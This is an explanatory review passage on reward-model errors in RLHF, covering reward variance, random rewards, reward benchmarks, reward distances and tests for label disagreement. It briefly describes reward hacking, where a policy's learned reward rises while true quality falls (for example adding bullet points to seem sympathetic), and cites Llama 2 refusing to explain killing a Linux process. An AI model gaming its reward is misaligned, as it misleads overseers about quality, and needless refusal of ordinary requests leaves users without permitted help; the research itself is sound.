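Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. A is complete, B leaves out a detail and C is wrong. The average reward at the start is −0.45.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Reward minus average | Pull |
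|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.0725 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| C | 0.70 | −1 | −0.55 | −0.385 |

A has the highest reward, but the pull toward B is more than four times as strong because B is more common. If we follow the equation forward, by time 60 the policy gives B 97% of the time and A only 2%. Almost every answer then has a reward of 0.8, so there is little difference in reward to learn from. The average reward doesn't reach 0.95 until roughly time 300.

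A language model's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes one output more likely also makes similar outputs more likely. The general equation adds the effect of every other output, weighted by its similarity to the output in question.

### Errors with little effect

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use this equation to classify reward errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward. Some errors are benign, meaning they make almost no difference.

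An error is usually harmless if the output's incorrect score is still below the policy's average score at the start. For example, if the reward model gives C −0.7 instead of −1, all three pulls shrink by about a sixth but keep their directions. But the error matters if the output is actually the best one, because training then suppresses it. It can also matter if the output closely resembles others with high scores, because training that makes those more likely may also raise its probability.

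Errors on very rare outputs are also benign, at least for a while. Let $Z$ be the set of outputs with incorrect scores, $\Delta$ the largest error, and $B$ the length of the longest vector that the policy uses to represent an output (1 in the example). Shang and colleagues proved that training on the incorrect rewards and training on the true ones give policies within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ up to time $T$ if

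$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\pi_0(Z)$ is the starting probability of producing any output in $Z$. A total variation distance of 0.01 means that the two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs differ by at most one percentage point.

The theorem requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with training time. For a distance of 0.01 and an error of 2 points, it is about one in 2.2 million at time 1 and one in 49 billion at time 2. The three-answer example ran for hundreds of units of time, so the theorem guarantees very little over a run that long.

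The theorem is probably much too conservative in most cases. Suppose there are only two outputs, and the reward model wrongly scores the rarer one 2 points above the other. If the rarer output starts with a probability of one in a million, it doesn't reach one half until about time 250,000, so the error is harmless in a short run. But the KL-regularized optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ would give that output a probability of 99.8%, so the error is disastrous there.

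### When a wrong score helps and when it hurts

An error can also speed up learning. Suppose the reward model scores B at −1, the same as C. Only A now has a positive pull, so the policy moves directly toward A. The table shows the average true reward with the correct and incorrect scores for B.

| Time | B scored 0.8 (correct) | B scored −1 (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 0.62 | −0.20 |
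| 10 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial. In the example, the error helps only after about time 10, because before then the correct reward gets most of the benefit of replacing wrong answers with nearly complete ones. A developer who had to stop training at time 5 would be better off with the correct reward.

A mediocre output can provably delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the best output's starting probability is $p$, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, compared with at most $p^{-1}$ when the mediocre output has the lowest score. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly, increasing by a factor of less than three when the best output becomes a million times rarer.

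In controlled experiments with the same three reward levels (1, 0.8 and −1), policies trained on the true reward first concentrated on the mediocre output and then stalled. When that output's reward was −1 instead of 0.8, they moved directly toward the best one. The gap in training time widened as the best output became rarer, and the trend was similar when the researchers estimated updates from samples instead of calculating them exactly.

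The theorem assumes that outputs are unrelated. If the best and mediocre outputs resemble each other, learning the mediocre one may not delay learning the best one. If their representations point in opposing directions, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best output. Shang and colleagues also assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

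Other errors are harmful. If the reward model scores a bad answer above the best one, training can make the bad answer dominant, which is reward hacking. A less obvious problem arises when a bad answer scores high but still below the best one. Suppose the reward model correctly scores A at 1 and B at 0.8, but gives the bad answer, C, 0.9. The starting average is then 0.88, and the pulls are 0.006 for A, −0.020 for B and 0.014 for C. The policy at first becomes more likely to give C, even though A still has the highest score and would eventually become dominant.

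The error that helped makes the reward model score B and C equally, while the error that hurt makes it score C above B. Both errors leave A ranked above B and C, so ranking accuracy could hardly differ between them. Shang and colleagues therefore propose accuracy measures that take the starting policy into account.

Another experiment tested what the theory implies for partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint an answer met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model before training, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial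 credit worked. A model may also learn nothing from an all-or-nothing reward if it never meets both constraints.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The stall in the three-answer example has a general cause. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures it by reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's reward and the policy's average reward:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\,\big]^2.$$

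It is high when the reward model gives clearly different rewards to the outputs the policy often produces. In the example, it falls from 0.71 at the start to about 0.02 during the stall.

When the variance is low, most outputs have nearly average rewards, so each output has little effect on the policy update. Small changes to the policy then barely change its expected reward. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of the variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum by a factor of 10. The proof also shows that the gradient of the expected reward can't suddenly steepen after a few updates.

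A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still barely change the policy if its scores are too close together, such as 0.02, 0.01 and 0 for A, B and C.

The paper proves that for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with another that ranks at most $2/N$ of output pairs correctly, where $N$ is the number of possible outputs, raises it quickly. With 1,000 outputs, that is 0.2% of pairs. The inaccurate model can give the best output a much higher reward than the rest and rank all the others in reverse order. It then ranks correctly only the pairs that include the best output, which make up exactly $2/N$ of the total. Even so, the training time is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the output that the model ranks highest.

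The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. Suppose there are two excellent answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that occasionally gives the first answer but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that occasionally gives the second answer but almost never the first.

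The researchers treated a strong reward model's scores as the true rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of preference pairs and made a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. They adjusted all the rewards to a common scale before using them to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. On Pythia's own outputs, the five trained models had accuracies of 59–66% and variances of 0.31–0.63. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the others.

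The true reward had a variance of 0.26, and one of the less accurate reward models worked better than it did for the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts). With longer training, gains from the learned rewards leveled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow.

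A second set of experiments paired several starting models with four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The reward model that gave the best result varied with the starting model. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest increase in true reward.

These findings apply to reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters.

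Random label flips can slow training for the same reason, because they shrink the gaps between rewards. Flipping 20% of labels reduces the reward variance from a gap of 1.39 by about 70%. Two label sources that favor the same answer in every pair can therefore train policies at different speeds, unless the developer rescales the rewards.

### Disagreement about a single decision

In a task with several steps, the effect of an error also depends on how often the policy reaches the state where the error occurs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies disagreements that arise from judges' beliefs about the agent. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer, safer road. A judge who expects the car to drive perfectly afterward prefers the cliff road, while a judge who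 expects mistakes prefers the safer one.

For each action, they compare the return that a judge expects with the return expected under the ideal belief, the one whose labels would produce the best policy. If the two differ by $\delta$ for one action in one state, the trained policy's return $J_\delta$ satisfies

$$J_\delta \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J^*$ is the return of the policy trained with ideal labels and $\gamma$ is the discount. With a difference of 2 and a discount of 0.9, the loss is at most 20.

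The loss is usually far below that limit. The proof bounds the loss by $\delta$ times the expected number of visits to the state, with later visits discounted, then replaces that number with its largest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the policy reaches the state in 1% of runs, and never twice in the same run, the loss is at most 0.02. The loss is zero if the disagreement doesn't change which action the labels favor.

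If judges misjudge at most one action per state, the same bound holds with the largest $\delta$, however many states have errors. The bound can fail with two errors in one state, because a judge who undervalues the best action by 1 point and overvalues another by 1 point could choose an action that is almost 2 points worse. The theorem also assumes noiseless labels on single steps and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state. In a neural network, an error in one state can change behavior in others.

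Dandekar and colleagues tested policies with shared parameters in a small grid world with cliffs. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated judge expected it to. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 if the judge expected no random moves and 3.49 if the judge expected them 10% of the time. Accurate expectations were usually but not always best. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, its average return was 3.11 if the judge expected no random moves and 1.47 if the judge expected the correct rate.

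A single video can change such beliefs. Before comparing clips of a self-driving car, some participants watched it drive safely and others watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clips more often, though the effect was small. So two groups could disagree about the same clips even if they wanted the same things from the car.

### Random rewards that improved some models

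In some experiments, a reward with no information about which answers were correct was almost as useful as the true reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Their standard reward was 1 if an answer's final result was correct and 0 otherwise, and they tried replacing it with several others. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 49.4%.

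| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matches a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Puts the result in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models trained the same way usually improved little or got worse when they were rewarded by coin toss or for wrong answers. The coin toss is the most puzzling case because it rewards and penalizes every kind of answer equally often, so on average it should not make any answer more or less likely.

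Shao and colleagues suggest that the gain came from clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). A 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 60% rise to 72%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code while reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, about half the total gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training,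 but the same opening made the Llama and OLMo models worse.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the role of clipping. Shao and colleagues had found that the improvement was no longer reliable without clipping, but Chen and colleagues found that the same model often improved without it and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that its contribution to an update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This calculation doesn't settle the matter, because the rest averages out to zero with random rewards. Over hundreds of updates, a small contribution that always has the same direction can add up to more than a larger random one.

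They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models, whose answers are mostly correct already. In support, they found gains in a stronger Llama model but not in a smaller Qwen-Math model. But their measure of expected damage equals the entire useful signal that correct rewards would have provided, so it captures how much information random rewards destroy, but not why accuracy rises. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and tests.

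Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after the model. Part of the apparent gain also came from the model adapting to the chat format, because the untrained model scored much higher without it.

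Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards reliably improved it, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internal layers and also concludes that such training activates memorized answers. But its tests count every question the model newly gets right as memorized, which assumes part of the conclusion.

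Memorization can't explain all the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on synthetic problems with two versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different stages of its original training. The later version had been trained on an additional 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. Each version produced a set of answers, and the researchers trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards, 16 times each.

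| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, the answers and rewards were the same, so the difference must come from the model trained on them. The averages are better evidence than the best runs, because choosing the best of 16 runs requires knowing which answers are correct.

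The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They suggest that the instruction draws out skills the model already has, and that random updates sometimes make the model use those skills more.

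A model's accuracy before training poorly predicts how much it can gain from training. Two other OLMo versions started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, leaves open why random rewards produce gains, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The experiments consistently show that a large improvement can reflect the starting model more than the reward. A developer comparing two sources of labels could therefore add a third run with random rewards to see how much of the improvement depends on the labels.

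## What label agreement and reward accuracy predict about the trained model

Developers usually choose their labels and reward model before they train a policy, so they rely on early measurements such as label agreement and ranking accuracy. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) argues that good results on such measurements may not lead to good results in the finished system, a problem it calls objective mismatch. The name comes from research on agents that learn to predict their environment and use the predictions to choose actions. In this research, the most accurate predictions overall do not always lead to the best actions.

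The reward model, the policy and the final evaluation have different targets, so progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, though developers often assume it does. Lambert and Calandra cite Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They also note that reward models' accuracy on held-out labels often peaks at 60–75%, and call for research into where the remaining errors come from. They wrote a position paper and left it to others to measure how well accuracy predicts a policy's quality.

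### An early test of accuracy against regret

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped for each model. The flips overlapped as much as possible, so training sets with 5% and 15% of labels flipped would disagree on 10% of the pairs. Each reward model served in turn as the "true" reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

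The researchers then used each reward model for best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 1,280, and for PPO without a KL penalty. They measured success by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward when using the substitute}}{\text{gain in true reward when using the true reward itself}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the substitute did no harm. The ratio's Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. So accuracy was informative, but policies still differed widely when their reward models had similar accuracy. Best-of-n is probably easier to predict because it only chooses among the starting model's outputs, while PPO can move the policy toward outputs unlike any in the test.

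These correlations are less certain than 90 combinations might suggest, because they come from only ten reward models. Random flips are also a mild form of disagreement. In another best-of-n test, the correlation was much lower when the researchers varied the amount of training data for the reward models than when they varied the size of the model.

Accuracy between two reward models is also the same whichever one we treat as the truth, but the reward lost by following the other can differ. Suppose one model gives answers A and B rewards of 1 and 0.9, while a second gives them 0 and 1. A policy that follows the second model gives B, which loses only 0.1 by the first model's rewards. A policy that follows the first gives A, which loses 1 by the second's. In the experiment, the losses also depended on which model was treated as the truth, although the accuracy did not.

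In the simplest case, accuracy would determine how much of a policy's apparent improvement is real. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions. If the accuracy is $a$, the real share of the gain is

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big),$$

which is 25% at an accuracy of two thirds, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Some combinations in the experiment were far from this curve. With the reward model trained on unflipped labels as the truth, stronger best-of-n selection hardly ever lowered the true reward. With the model trained on 15% flipped labels as the truth, it eventually did so for nearly every substitute, even at similar accuracy.

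The researchers also varied the test pairs. Using outputs from the model they were going to train lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because training soon moves the policy to answers of that quality. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two helped slightly, and rewriting the test prompts weakened the prediction for PPO.

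A moderate KL penalty seemed to make PPO more predictable. The correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 at a β of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.1. But the main experiment, which also had no penalty, gave 0.61, so part of the rise may be chance.

### Current benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* tested the link on a larger scale. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Separately, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from a version of Tülu 3 on seven tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results of their choices.

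The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, about as good as a DPO model that averaged 60.3. They reported the best saved version of each policy across several training settings, which may have made the reward models look more alike than they would in a single run.

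Some high-scoring reward models still gave poor results, particularly when they were fine-tuned from a different model than the policy was. The policy started from the Tülu project's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, and the unsuccessful reward models started from Meta's own fine-tuned version. Both versions come from the same pretrained model, so sharing a pretrained model was not enough to ensure good results. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

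*RewardBench 2* scores may also predict best-of-n results less well in specialized subjects. *PRMB* (2026) reports that in counseling conversations, these scores had a correlation of 0.63 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.70 for its own counseling benchmark. The reported p-values imply that it tested only nine reward models, far too few to establish that one benchmark is better. It also measured success narrowly, by how closely an answer resembled a human counselor's.

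*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular person wants. It uses 2,830 questions, each with the asker's requirements. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the requirements and one that avoided them. Human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they met the requirements. The first kind averaged nearly 5 and the second about 1.5, although both were accurate and relevant. The best reward model picked the answer that met the requirements 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject.

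In this main test, the reward models received no information about the asker. They must have done better than chance because many people share some requirements, or because the rejected answers were also somewhat less helpful (4.3–4.6 on the raters' scale, against 4.9–5.0 for the chosen ones). Adding the asker's past questions to the input lowered accuracy, because ordinary reward models have not learned to use them.

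Accuracy on this benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03–0.14 for two older sets of personalized preferences. Ma and colleagues overstate this result when they call their benchmark a faithful predictor, because they compared only six reward models, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They point out that each accuracy score comes from roughly a thousand pairs. That makes each score fairly precise, but it does not increase the number of reward models.

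### Counting only the errors that matter

One reason for these weak correlations is that ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes hardly affect training. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that forgives a mistake if the rejected answer's reward is below the policy's average. Writing $\bar r$ for that average, it counts an error only when

$$r(y_l) \ge \max\{r(y_w),\, \bar r\,\}.$$

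Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.4, while the policy's average reward is 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training will tend to make the rejected answer less likely anyway. But the preferred answer is also below average, so training will tend to make it less likely too. If that answer is excellent, the mistake is harmful, and harm-aware accuracy fails to count it.

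One study trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, repeating each pairing three times, and used another reward model as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually gave better results. The pattern also held with different prompts and with a GPT model as the judge. But in the main experiment every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, only a correlation above about 0.56 would be statistically significant, so the evidence for harm-aware accuracy is its repeated advantage across experiments.

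Giving more weight to outputs that the policy often produces did not consistently help. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* predicted the results less well than accuracy on the training prompts. The correlations may have been low partly because the four language models came from three families, so no reward model could share a family with all of them. Shang and colleagues suggest two broader causes: labels record only the order of the answers, and benchmarks leave out many relevant prompts and outputs.

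Another approach is to check why a reward model prefers an answer. Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three benchmarks. It used Gemini 3 Pro to write reference reasons for each correct choice and to check whether the reward model's reasons matched them.

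| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Correct choices with unsound reasons: Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with unsound reasons: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate as reward models, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons far more often. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. In one example, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer, but only because the answer has bullet points. A policy trained on that preference could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

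Across the seven reward models, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.22–0.38 with the policies' average scores. When a choice counted only if it was correct and had sound reasons, the correlation was 0.92–0.96. Much of this difference comes from the one policy that failed, which was trained with RRM-32B. The published scores for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.65–0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81–0.92 for the stricter measure. Developers want to predict such failures, but one example is little evidence that the stricter measure will predict the next one.

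Training a reward model only on whether it chooses correctly can make its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. This may be relevant to the experiment by Lee and colleagues in which the less accurate of two reward models led to the preferred policy.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

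One can also compare two reward functions directly, after removing differences that cannot change which policy is best. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance of this kind called EPIC, for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison". It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

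Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently from distributions chosen in advance. The formula removes potential shaping. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward and $m$ is the average potential, the four terms change by

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s), \quad \gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s'), \quad \Phi(s) - \gamma m, \quad \gamma m - \gamma^2 m,$$

which add up to zero.

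EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards and converts it to the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A small distance limits the regret from using one reward's optimal policy when the other reward is the true one. In experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments.

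EPIC draws states independently, so it includes impossible moves, such as a car jumping across a city in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be badly wrong about moves this different from its training data. Its alternative, DARD, draws next states from those the environment could produce.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further by also ignoring how a reward is divided among chance outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. One version of their distance uses the standard form

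$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under any fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random. It then divides each standardized reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Their main guarantee covers any switch between two policies that looks neutral or beneficial under reward $R_2$. If the switch is from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, the loss under $R_1$ satisfies

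$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under $R_1$, $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower limit, so a large distance means that some such switch really is costly. EPIC's limit instead grows with the size of the rewards, which can be far larger than the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

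| Distance | Differences it ignores | Proven link to regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping and positive scaling | Upper limit, relative to the size of the rewards | 0.778 |
| DARD | Shaping and positive scaling | None | 0.782 |
| STARC | Shaping, positive scaling and redistribution among chance outcomes | Upper and lower limits, relative to the range of returns | 0.856 |

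The correlations come from 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions.

For a chatbot that gives one complete answer, the STARC standard form is simple: subtract the average reward for the prompt. In the opening example, with equal weight on the three answers, the judges' rewards for A, B and C become:

| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | −1 |
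| Second | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The second and third judges' rewards each correlate at 0.5 with the first judge's, so they are equally far from it, even though only the third judge changes the top answer. The guarantee covers the worst possible switch between policies, and replacing B with C lowers the reward as much as replacing A with B.

These distances are harder to apply to a real language model because there are far too many possible answers to average over, and a sample from the starting model can miss the unusual answers that training will favor. Estimates from samples can also be inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between two rewards whose true distance was 0, although their estimates ranked several rewards correctly by similarity.

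These distances also don't reflect the scale of the rewards, which affects the policy when a KL penalty has a fixed weight. Shang and colleagues note that the distances don't account for how training proceeds either.

### A procedure for testing a disagreement

A developer eventually has to train on both label sets to find out whether their disagreement matters, but best-of-n sampling offers a first check that takes less compute. The developer fits several reward models to each label set, has them all choose from the same sampled answers, and measures how often their choices match. Some mismatches are normal, since Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often made different choices even when fitted to the same labels. If reward models fitted to different label sets match almost as often as those fitted to the same set, the difference in labels may add little disagreement.

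A larger n shows what happens under stronger selection. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. But best-of-n can't test answers that the starting model almost never gives, so it can't replace training.

The next step is to train several policies on each label set, with a new seed each time for both the reward model and the policy, while keeping the prompts, answer pairs, starting model and training settings the same. Suppose five runs with one label set have an average win rate of 62% and five with the other average 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each set. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then roughly −1 to 5 points, so the labels might make no difference or a substantial one.

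To call the two label sets interchangeable, the developer should decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval around the estimated difference is within that limit. Failing to find a difference is not enough. With the same variation between runs, narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take about nine runs per label set. That takes a lot of compute for a large model, but a first test can use a smaller one.

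Two policies can have the same win rate and still give different answers, so the comparison should include the outputs themselves. Developers can estimate the KL divergence between two policies by sampling answers from one and calculating the probability that each policy assigns to them. If the divergence is much larger between policies trained on different labels than between policies trained on the same labels with different seeds, the labels have changed behavior, even if the win rates are equal. People can then read answers from policies trained on each set of labels to see what changed.

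Important behaviors such as inventing facts, giving in to a user's objections or helping with dangerous requests need their own tests. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences. Two of the models preferred harmful advice in 86–97% of pairs on other subjects, but their overall scores on the researchers' general evaluation fell by less than 5.5 points and were still higher than the score of an unmodified reward model built on Qwen.

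Detecting rare behaviors requires many samples. If a policy shows no sign of a behavior in 300 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ordinary prompts may also miss behavior that appears only in particular situations, so it helps to add prompts on the topics where the labels disagreed most.

Finally, the developer should repeat the comparison on unfamiliar prompts, with longer training and with a weaker KL penalty. In Metcalf and colleagues' walker experiment, label sources that had seemed equivalent led to different returns after longer training. Even a thorough test applies only to the starting model and training method used. A new model may often give an answer that the old one almost never gave, and disagreement about that answer could then affect what the model learns.

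### Why agreement is still worth measuring

This procedure takes many training runs, whereas measuring agreement only requires some judges to label the same pairs. Measuring agreement is also a good way to catch careless work. Someone who picks answers at random will match another judge about half the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT's labelers. Suppose a developer gives each new judge 50 pairs that a reliable judge has already labeled and reviews anyone who matches on 30 or fewer. This would flag about 94% of judges who pick at random and only about 3% of those whose true agreement rate is 73%.

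A low score is a reason to check someone's labels but not to delete them, because the person may have misunderstood the instructions or have different values. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out such workers didn't help. Label quality can still matter a good deal. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned a widely used preference dataset, used it to compare many reward models, and found that the better ones produced better-aligned policies.

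Agreement also provides a record of whose judgments went into a system. If doctors and patients label the same medical answers, a developer can report how often the two groups differ and on which questions. This is useful even if the disagreement doesn't change the current policy, because patients may reasonably want to know that the developer followed the doctors' view. A developer who keeps each person's labels, with their reasons where possible, can also retrain later with a different balance between the groups, which isn't possible if only the majority label is stored.
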